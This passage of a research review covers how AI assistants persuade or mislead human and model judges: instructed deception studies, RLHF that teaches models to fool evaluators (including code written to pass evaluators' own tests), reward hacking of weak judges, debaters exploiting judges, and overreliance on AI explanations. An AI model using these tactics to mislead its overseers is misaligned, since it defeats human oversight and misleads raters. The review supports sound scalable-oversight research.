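Participants in the experiments above had no money at stake. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. Some quiz takers chatted with human persuaders, who earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for. Others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the persuader. Persuaders were randomly assigned a right or wrong answer to argue for, and quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

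Liu and colleagues also had 180 people take the quiz alone, providing an unassisted baseline that Jones and colleagues lacked. When Claude argued for a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% when a human did. But people working alone were wrong on 29.8% of questions. Accuracy with a deceptive Claude was 15.1 points below that baseline, so most of the people who chose its wrong answer would probably have been wrong without it.

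The researchers later ran a second study with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other three. They show the average accuracy if the persuader is right half the time, and the break-even point.

| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Average at half and half | Break-even share |
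|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 70.7% | 68% |

When half the arguments were for the right answer and half for a wrong one, the human persuaders caused no net change in accuracy, while Claude lowered its judges' accuracy by about 1.5 points and DeepSeek by about 4.6. DeepSeek's break-even share is higher mainly because people did better alone on its questions, so arguments for the right answer had less room to help. On questions of this kind, most current assistants are right much more often than any of these break-even shares. Using one would therefore usually raise average accuracy but lower it on the items where the assistant is wrong, though the exact figures might not carry over.

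Claude also became less persuasive over time. It began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but compliance fell by roughly one point with each question, mostly when it was arguing for wrong answers. People who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it followed its later advice less, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. This conflicts with Jones and colleagues' finding that people did not learn without feedback. Payment for accuracy, an explicit warning about AI partners and twice as many questions could each explain the difference, and no experiment has separated their effects.

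Liu and colleagues suspect that Claude was persuasive because it sounded certain. It wrote about 70 words per conversation, compared with 14 for a human persuader, and used more words like "completely" and "totally". Those words predicted compliance even after the researchers accounted for length. However, this is a correlation based on word counts, and DeepSeek used such words more often than Claude but persuaded fewer people.

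### When judges could have checked

In all of these experiments, people could check the assistant's arguments only against their own knowledge. In the experiment by Møller and colleagues on questions about online videos, people could open the evidence with one click. An assistant that turned deceptive in the last of three rounds lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points among people who watched the relevant part of the video and by about 30 points among those who did not, compared with having no assistant. Seeing the evidence therefore seems to have prevented most of the loss in accuracy.

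These comparisons understate the harm the assistant did, because it also made people less likely to watch. Without an assistant, people watched the relevant part of the long videos for about 70% of questions. In the deceptive round, they watched it for about 40%. Weighting the accuracy of those who watched and those who didn't by these shares gives roughly 43% correct overall for long videos, compared with about 75% for people who had no assistant. This overall drop is about as large as the drop among people who did not watch, because many who would otherwise have watched did not.

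Two rounds of honest help may have encouraged this. Among people who would later get the deceptive assistant, the share of long-video questions answered by asking the assistant without opening the video rose from 38% in the first round to 54% in the second. It was still 51% when the assistant's answers turned false. Some people did become suspicious. For short videos, 15.7% of answers in the deceptive round came from people who asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part, about twice the share among people whose assistant stayed honest.

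Møller and colleagues caution that their results reflect trust built by earlier helpful answers, so an assistant that deceived people from the start might do less harm. The honest assistant raised accuracy by 27 to 35 points among people who did not watch. The deceptive assistant gave correct information only about one time in ten during its last round, so net harm was almost inevitable in that round, and we can infer little from it about ordinary chatbots that make occasional errors.

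### Training for approval can make errors more convincing

So far the assistants were misleading because someone had told them to be. Training could produce a similar result without anyone intending it, because a developer who rewards a model for human approval rewards it for whatever raises approval. Judges approve of an answer either by correctly accepting a right one or by mistakenly accepting a wrong one. With *q*, *r* and *w* as in the formula for assisted accuracy, the approval rate is

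*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*)

A model can increase approval by being right more often, by making its right answers easier to recognise, or by making its wrong answers harder to spot. The last of these lowers *w*, so judges' accuracy falls while approval rises. If the model can't improve its answers, it can increase approval only by becoming more convincing.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was an early demonstration with real judges. The researchers trained one small model to answer two-option questions from QuALITY with a supporting argument, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used either a reward model trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot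 had mostly written a few simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer with the text in front of them, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after this training. The false-positive rate in the last column is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted as correct, measured on items that both versions of the model got wrong.

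| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before → after training | False-positive rate, before → after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward from two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

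The models barely became more accurate. In the first row, judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on the earlier ones, so they had not become careless.

Training changed the outputs in ways that defeated the judges' usual checks. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one option and ended by defending the other, which alerted judges to the error. After training, it argued consistently and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so evaluators relied on tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests but every test its evaluator had written. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the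 evaluator's first test.

On the same questions, the same kind of judge accepted more wrong answers after the model was trained than before. The study can't show how many of these errors are overreliance, because no group judged the questions without the model's argument.

Wen and colleagues also trained the models on true correctness instead of a stand-in for human judgment. Accuracy improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This supports their explanation that the flawed reward caused the larger rise. But training on true correctness is practical only where developers can check answers automatically, as they could here because the questions came with answer keys and the programs with tests.

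### Does the demonstration hold up?

The most detailed criticism comes from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They examined the original code and found that the question-answering model received only the beginning of each story during training. In more than 86% of cases, that part did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models received none of the story, so they could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model could therefore learn little from the reward except how to be persuasive.

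Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern, in which reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. They then repeated the version with general chat preferences, but gave both models the full story, used a newer model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the conflict between reward and accuracy disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the conflict did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the right answers, but the original result also depended on the model or prompt.

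The original researchers replied that they withheld the information deliberately, since real evaluators often lack the time to check a long source. This reply has some merit, because a rater who can't check a claim is in much the same position as a reward model without the story. But the model's own access to the story was cut too, and a developer would normally try to give a model what it needs to answer. The critics' objection therefore gives strong reason to doubt the size of the question-answering effect, but less reason to doubt that unverifiable claims invite persuasion.

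This objection applies less to the programming result, because only about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. But that result also has the least statistical support, with ten evaluators and a *p*-value of 0.049. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat any of the human evaluations, so nobody yet knows whether their better-trained model's wrong answers would mislead judges. A model that is right 72% of the time could still be very convincing when it is wrong. They accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, and point out that this has already happened in deployed systems trained on user feedback.

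Later work confirms that reinforcement learning can teach models to persuade when that is the goal. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, built training environments from records of people persuading each other and found that even small models became significantly more persuasive in them. Because these models were rewarded for persuasion, the result doesn't show how often ordinary training for approval has the same effect.

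Wrong answers may be difficult to detect from a model's internal activity. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small classifier that reads this activity for signs that the model's output is wrong. Earlier researchers had used a probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when it saw a trigger. That probe scored 99.3% at separating good programs from bad, on a measure where chance is 50%. On the models trained for approval, the best probe did little better than chance, possibly because a model trained to sabotage code needs an internal signal for when to do it, while a model trained for approval may have no internal sign that its convincing answer is wrong.

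## Does hearing the opposing argument protect the judge?

Nobody in a consultancy has a reason to object to the assistant's answer, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the same is true of an ordinary chat with a model. Judges are usually more accurate when they hear both sides than when they hear only one. Whether they are also more accurate than judges with no assistance depends largely on whether they can check what the two sides tell them.

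### Why debate should help, and why it might not

Each side in a debate gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Someone defending a false answer has to keep every claim consistent with the evidence, while the opponent needs to find only one clear contradiction. If judges penalize refuted claims, training AI systems to win debates should teach them to avoid claims an opponent can refute.

The idea that hearing the opposing argument protects the judge assumes that the judge can tell a sound rebuttal from an unsound one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a debate between two copies of a model about why a family in a science-fiction story is travelling. One copy argued that they were missionaries hoping to colonise new planets, and quoted a character's plan to build up a community. The other argued that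 they wanted money, and quoted a grandfather who mentions a hundred million dollars. Each then accused the other of misreading its quotation. A judge who couldn't read the story would learn little from that exchange except that the two sides disagreed.

A dishonest debater might also win by making the dispute too complicated to follow, a problem Beth Barnes described in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". Michael and colleagues accept that the best arguments on both sides of some questions may be too complex for the judge. They hope the judge would then be unsure instead of confidently wrong.

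### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

The first clear successes came from experiments in which debaters could show the judge reliable evidence. Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. The questions came from the dataset of long stories that Parrish and colleagues had used for their short written debates, but the judge could not open the story. Debaters wrote up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The software highlighted passages copied word for word, which prevented debaters from inventing quotations, though they could still quote selectively. A consultant had twice the space, to keep the amount of text per round the same.

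Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo drafted each argument 16 times, and a model chose the most persuasive draft. In the main test, 21 people gave 953 judgments on 47 questions.

| Who argued | Judges' accuracy with debate | With consultancy | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|
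| Skilled people (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 drafts (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% | 60% |

The 50% is an approximation based on judges' opening estimates, which were nearly always close to even. Khan and colleagues measured their 60% in a separate experiment where people saw only the question and the two answers.

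Debate beat consultancy by 10 points in two of the three comparisons. Consultancy was still much better than no help, even though the consultant defended the wrong answer half the time. The judges had never seen the stories, so even a one-sided selection of real quotations gave them some information. One-sided help therefore did no net harm in these experiments, but human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

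Most of those errors occurred because the judge failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the mistaken consultancies that Michael and colleagues examined and 74% of those that Khan and colleagues examined. A judge who sees no contrary quotation can't know whether none exists or the consultant is holding it back. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to produce any such quotation. When judges of debates erred, it was most often because the honest debater had overlooked good evidence or used it badly.

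Debate also brought judges' confidence closer to their accuracy. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the average gap between the two was 0.11 for human debate and 0.17 for human consultancy. Under the experiment's scoring rule, a judge who answered 50–50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges of human consultancies did worse, averaging −1.24 despite being right 74% of the time, because confident errors and the penalty for extra rounds outweighed their correct answers. Judges of human debates averaged −0.89, but even they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

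GPT-4 was the exception because it argued poorly for wrong answers, which left an opponent few convincing false arguments to rebut. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended a wrong answer and 74% if it defended the right one. More recent models defend false answers far more convincingly than GPT-4 did in 2023. Khan and colleagues varied persuasiveness directly, using language models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If human judges respond the same way, an opponent becomes more valuable as assistants get better at arguing.

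Much of the benefit comes from the verified quotations, though. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, model judges became less accurate in both formats. When they kept the quotations and removed the arguments, the judges were more accurate than with both. People had also favored quotations in the one-turn written debates. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 81% relied mostly on quotations. The researchers warn that without verified evidence, a dishonest debater could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer is right.

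### What happens when nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, programming, logic and general knowledge, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. All the judges were language models, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued both sides.

Debate beat consultancy on these tasks too. But the researchers also had each judge answer the questions directly, with no arguments, which is a harder baseline to beat. On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate than when answering directly (*p* = 0.037), and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with debate, and so did Gemini 1.5 Pro when it judged copies of itself. The researchers conclude that debate gave small benefits or none to judges that were weaker than the debaters but not extremely weak. On tasks with a hidden article,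 debate helped most judges, but letting them read the article helped more.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the consultant must argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore tested open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it chooses and the other must oppose it. Judges in open debate were much better than judges in open consultancy at rejecting the chosen answer when it was wrong, and a little worse at accepting it when it was right.

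That tradeoff does not always improve average accuracy. If the first debater chooses correctly 85% of the time, each point of accuracy that judges lose on those questions cancels 5.7 points gained on the other 15%. On the hidden-article tasks, overall accuracy was higher with open consultancy than with debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well in both formats, and the weaker judges did worse with debate. The tradeoff looks better for training, where a model is rewarded for errors the judge misses.

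The debaters in these experiments were far weaker than current models. The experiments also involved no people, so they could not show how a human non-expert would do without a hidden text to consult.

### People judging unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested that in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of true and false statements for each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The participants were fluent English speakers recruited online and were told not to look anything up. Across five experiments, the researchers collected 507 human judgments. The main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant.

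One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the government banned such flights, which held back an existing market. According to the false one, it funded exploratory research and then decided supersonic travel was not viable. The debater defending the truth pointed out that Concorde, a British-French supersonic airliner, carried paying passengers from 1976. The opponent replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't yet work.

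Participants first chose between two broader statements, in this case about whether humans had ever built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers wanted about half of them to start with the false belief, so when the numbers were uneven, they randomly dropped some responses from the larger group. They did this because high accuracy after a debate would prove little if most people already knew the truth. To detect both benefit and harm, a study also needs enough people who start out wrong and enough who start out right.

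The table shows what happened to their answers on the specific statements. The counts of people who switched are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, before → after | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Started right, switched to the wrong answer | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Started wrong, switched to the right answer | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
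| Average confidence out of 100, before → after | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Consultancy barely changed average accuracy, but 34 of 80 people changed their minds, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. If half the consultants disagreed with the person they were talking to, as random assignment would produce, then most people who met with disagreement gave in. People who talked to consultants also ended up more confident than those who read debates, with no gain in accuracy to justify it.

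With debate, people who were initially wrong switched about three times as often as people who were initially right. Debate seems to have protected correct answers better than it corrected mistakes. Among people who started with the false broader belief, accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, so most still chose the false statement after reading a good case against it.

The improvement after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028) and the change after consultancy was not, but that alone doesn't establish that debate is better. A simple test of the 19-point difference between the two changes gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, before correcting for the number of comparisons in the study. This is decent but not overwhelming evidence of a real difference.

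The 16-point gain from debate is probably an overestimate, because the 92 people in that group happened to start well below 50% and so had more room than usual to improve. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before a group discussion. One improved from 52.0% to 63.0% and the other from 50.5% to 54.3%, but neither change was significant after correction. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a useful gain of about 10 points, though people were still wrong about four times in ten.

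Judges' confidence was less informative than it had been with verified quotations. In Khan and colleagues' study, 94% of debate judgments made with at least 75% confidence were correct. In Carro and colleagues' study, which used a different confidence scale, the figure was 74% with a cut-off of 75. The different scales mean the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but discarding hesitant judgments would have left a much higher error rate in Carro and colleagues' study.

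The researchers also asked another 89 people about a different statement on the same topic as the debate. Their accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the original statement beforehand. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. It might, but 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing.

Some of the gain may have come from reminding people of things they half knew. Anyone who has heard of Concorde, for example, can settle the supersonic question as soon as a debater mentions the plane. A debate about a new technical result offers fewer such reminders, so the gain may be smaller there. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, but no subject experts checked them.

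### Voting after a debate

Developers often collect several ratings of the same item, so a debate doesn't have to convince every judge. Carro and colleagues used their existing data to form 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When they weighted each vote by the person's confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. The groups gained about 19 percentage points, compared with about 13 for their individual members.

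Groups gained more because voting exaggerates whichever way individuals lean. If three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three independent judges is right about 65% of the time, but if each has a 45% chance, the majority is right only about 43% of the time. Debate moved individual accuracy across the 50% mark, and voting enlarged the difference. Voting is therefore dangerous on items where an assistant misleads most people. If a persuasive false argument leaves each judge with a 25% chance of being right, a majority of three is right only 16% of the time. Real judges who read the same argument are also not independent, since a persuasive false argument tends to mislead all of them.

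Khan and colleagues started from higher accuracy and gained more from pooling. They combined up to six people's judgments of debates on the same question, weighted by confidence, and raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. They could not tell whether the gain came from cancelling out judges' mistakes or from giving the honest debater several chances to argue well.

In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, groups of two to four people discussed the question for three to ten minutes. Discussion did not improve on simple voting, and individual accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

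### When the judge is a model

Debate has been less reliable for model judges than for human ones. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance, and it fell by a similar amount after consultancy. The small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Three other commercial models showed no significant change.

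The researchers suggest that the commercial models already knew most of the facts and had little to gain, while small models could not evaluate the arguments. This explanation would fit earlier results, in which debate did not help judges that were much weaker than the debaters or identical to them. But people and models differ in too many ways for the comparison to be conclusive.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to explaining the mixed results. In its version of debate, a strong model proposes an answer and argues for it. A copy of that model, acting as critic, then decides whether it agrees. A weaker model sees the problem, the answer and both arguments, and rules the answer right or wrong. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers a program can check. The baseline was open consultancy,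 the same arrangement without the critic.

They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. They also reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked through the problem itself instead of repeating what it had heard.

| Debater → judge | Task | Change in judge's score when a critic takes part | Judge checked for itself, without → with critic |
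|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4, not significant | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2, not significant | 67% → 53% |

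In the three pairings where the critic helped, it was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what it said. For example, if a critic claims that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program on that input. The two judges that did not benefit more often treated the objection as one party's opinion to weigh against another's. Their critics were also no better than they were at spotting errors, so even following the critic faithfully would have helped them little.

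Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule, and the researchers treat theirs as a hypothesis, but a developer can test it before relying on a critic.

When the critic helped, it mainly reduced overreliance. Judges' rate of accepting wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. In the earlier experiments, open debate also protected judges against wrong answers, but it made them somewhat less accurate on right ones. The critic's freedom to agree may explain the difference, since a debater who must always object will sometimes persuade a judge to reject a right answer. On programming, adding a second consultant did not help as much as adding a critic, so the benefit did not come only from giving the judge more to read.

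Further argument made hardly any difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who also saw rebuttals. A single independent check provided nearly all the benefit of a full debate and used fewer resources.

### Does training help the judge or teach debaters to exploit it?

All the debaters above were models following instructions or people following rules. A developer who adopted debate would also train models to win. That training could make the honest side more informative, or it could teach both sides to manipulate the judge.

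Arnesen and colleagues found modest evidence that hearing the opposing argument can help the judge. They trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, by having it debate copies of itself about stories hidden from the judge, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4-Turbo. They rewarded the model according to how confident the judge was in its side, and never told the model which answers were right. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved (*p* < 10⁻⁶). Training a consultant in the same way made it more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

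Training led debaters to quote about twice as many words from the story and consultants to quote 70% fewer, although the consultants' figure varied a lot. Nearly everything consultants quoted in a second speech repeated the first. Debaters that did well with the training judge also did well with a different model, GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned the quirks of the training judge.

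The experiment also separated the effect of hearing two sides from the effect of rebuttal. Averaged over the course of training, the judge was right

- 68% of the time with a single consultant
- 72% when the researchers averaged its separate verdicts on a consultant for each answer
- 75% when it read both consultants' speeches together, although neither consultant had seen the other's
- 77% with debate

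Seeing both cases side by side therefore accounts for 7 of the 9 points separating consultancy and debate. The other 2 points could come from rebuttal or from the debaters' better training, though judges were just as accurate in one-turn debates without rebuttals as in two-turn debates. Results were similar for human judges who read written rebuttals and for models that read a critic's follow-up. Refutation was the original reason to expect debate to work, but so far it has contributed less than having someone present the other side.

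According to Carro and colleagues, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as the judge and saw accuracy on mathematical reasoning rise, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Zachary Kenton and a partly different team from the 2024 study compared debate with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model replaces human raters. They trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. Without a critic, the model soon found answers that the judge wrongly approved, and it got worse at mathematics. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable throughout training and raised the model's peak accuracy. But the researchers had to constrain the debaters to keep the contest balanced, because a critic trained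 without constraints may itself learn to fool the judge.

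## Do AI explanations help raters catch errors or accept them?

Raters who get AI help are much more likely to see a verdict with an explanation than a debate. In most experiments, the explanation made people more likely to accept the verdict whether or not it was correct, which raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. The main exceptions gave people evidence they could check themselves.

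An explanation can expose a mistake because it gives the reader something to check. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had ChatGPT fact-check claims using Wikipedia. One true claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, then explained that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. People who read the explanation noticed that it supported the claim, which they could not have seen from the verdict alone.

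But an explanation can also make a wrong verdict look well reasoned. Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third all-time with 2,326 wins, when he actually ranks fifth. When the researchers told ChatGPT to defend the claim, it cited Wikipedia for the third-place ranking, and some people believed it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that people rarely work through each explanation, because this takes effort. Instead, people form a general view of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that view.

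### Explanations compared with a plain answer

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in nearly all the early studies that seemed to show explanations help, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that pushed people to agree with the AI would therefore raise their accuracy, and using the AI's answers alone would have raised it further.

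They therefore chose items on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants decided whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted the words or sentences in a review that supported the AI's answer, or gave an argument of up to two sentences for an LSAT answer. Each condition had about 100 participants, who earned more for correct answers and were told after each answer whether it was right.

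Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people more accurate on all three tasks. On beer reviews, their accuracy rose from 82% to 89%, which was also better than the AI alone. Adding an explanation made no significant difference on any task; with one, accuracy on beer reviews was 88%. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, so their average accuracy changed little.

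With book reviews, however, the explanation improved accuracy by about 5% even when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably obvious, and the researchers suspect that seeing them taught participants to rely on it less. An explanation seems to do the most harm when the error is already hard to spot.

Better explanations did not solve the problem. One of the researchers picked out convincing passages by hand. Participants rated these explanations more useful than the AI's own but were no more accurate with them. Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the AI's second choice whenever its confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

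Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI. In a coded sample of participants' own accounts, 42% of those who had seen explanations mentioned using them, but only about 5% mentioned using them to test the AI's reasoning.

### When the explanation is wrong

Si and colleagues measured the effect of wrong explanations more directly. Eighty people, in five groups of 16, each judged 20 claims from a dataset whose writers had tried to fool fact-checkers. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim and wrote a short explanation with a verdict. The verdict was right 78% of the time. The table shows people's accuracy separately for claims ChatGPT got right and claims it got wrong, including for groups that never saw its verdict.

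| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.5 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.0 |
| Explanations for both verdicts | about 69% | 73% | 56% | – |
| Paragraphs and ChatGPT's explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

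The two approximate figures are calculated from the split. A dash means the researchers gave no average time.

On average, people judged claims as accurately with AI explanations as with the source paragraphs, and took less than half the time. When an explanation was wrong, people accepted it 65% of the time. Unaided people got 51% of the same claims wrong, so most of these errors would have happened anyway, and overreliance accounts for the remaining 14 points. That estimate is uncertain because each person saw only four or five such claims, and a simple two-sided test on the published averages gives a *p*-value of about 0.10. The 19-point gap in accuracy between explanations and paragraphs on those claims is better supported, with a *p*-value of about 0.03.

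The explanations still did far more good than harm. They raised accuracy by 26 points when they were right and lowered it by 14 points when they were wrong, so on these figures they would lower average accuracy only if they were right less than about 35% of the time.

Showing explanations for both verdicts, which works like a one-turn debate, removed the overreliance. Compared with showing a single explanation, it raised accuracy by 21 points where ChatGPT's own verdict was wrong but lowered it by 14 points where the verdict was right. With effects of this size, showing both explanations improves average accuracy only if the assistant is right less than 60% of the time.

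People who saw both the explanation and the source paragraphs took the most time. Most of those who overcame a wrong explanation credited the paragraphs. But when the explanation was wrong, the group judged only 43% of claims correctly, compared with 54% on the same claims for people who saw the paragraphs without an AI verdict. With 16 people per group, that difference could be due to chance, but a much larger study later found the same pattern.

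### Nine ways to present one fact-check

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested which parts of an AI fact-checker's output helped raters. The fact-checker splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects word-for-word quotations as evidence, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict as its confidence.

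They concentrated on the 280 sentences where no more than 62% of runs agreed. On these, unaided people had been right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. The 71.3% came from a majority vote, but the comparison of different kinds of help scored individual ratings, which are less accurate. The baseline for the table is therefore 67.3%, the accuracy of unaided individuals in that comparison. Each of the ten groups had about 72 people.

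| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict alone | no significant change | gain | lower, not significantly |
| Verdict and confidence | no significant change | gain | loss |
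| Evidence and reasoning, with or without confidence | no significant change | gain | lower, not significantly |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | no significant change | 84% | loss |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

"Gain" and "loss" mark statistically significant changes. The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row.

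Evidence alone was the only form of help that significantly raised average accuracy (*p* = 0.023). When the AI was wrong, raters with evidence alone were right 64% of the time, while raters who saw the same kind of evidence plus the AI's reasoning and verdict were right only about 45% of the time. Both the tutorial and a warning above the AI's output said that the assistant could make mistakes.

Jain and colleagues conclude that raters rely too much on a verdict when it comes with something else, such as reasoning or a confidence score. The data do not support such a sharp distinction. A verdict with a confidence score did significant harm when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.042), but a verdict alone may have only just missed significance (*p* ≥ 0.054). Treating a verdict alone as safe would therefore be risky.

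Showing opposite verdicts side by side prevented overreliance but didn't help raters even when the AI was right. The researchers note that this display had twice as much text as any other and that they had not trained the model to argue both sides, so raters may have ignored it.

Raw search results made no difference either, so selecting the relevant quotations seems to have been what helped. A less honest assistant could also do damage at this step. Jain and colleagues counted the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict was wrong, even if the quotations it had found were sound and supported the opposite verdict. Their result therefore shows that people can often draw a better conclusion than the AI from the same evidence, but not how well they would do if the assistant left out the quotation that mattered. Such omissions were the main way human and AI consultants misled judges about hidden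 stories.

"No measurable harm" also doesn't rule out some harm. If the estimate for evidence is about as precise as those for the other forms, the data would still be compatible with a loss of around six points on cases where the AI was wrong.

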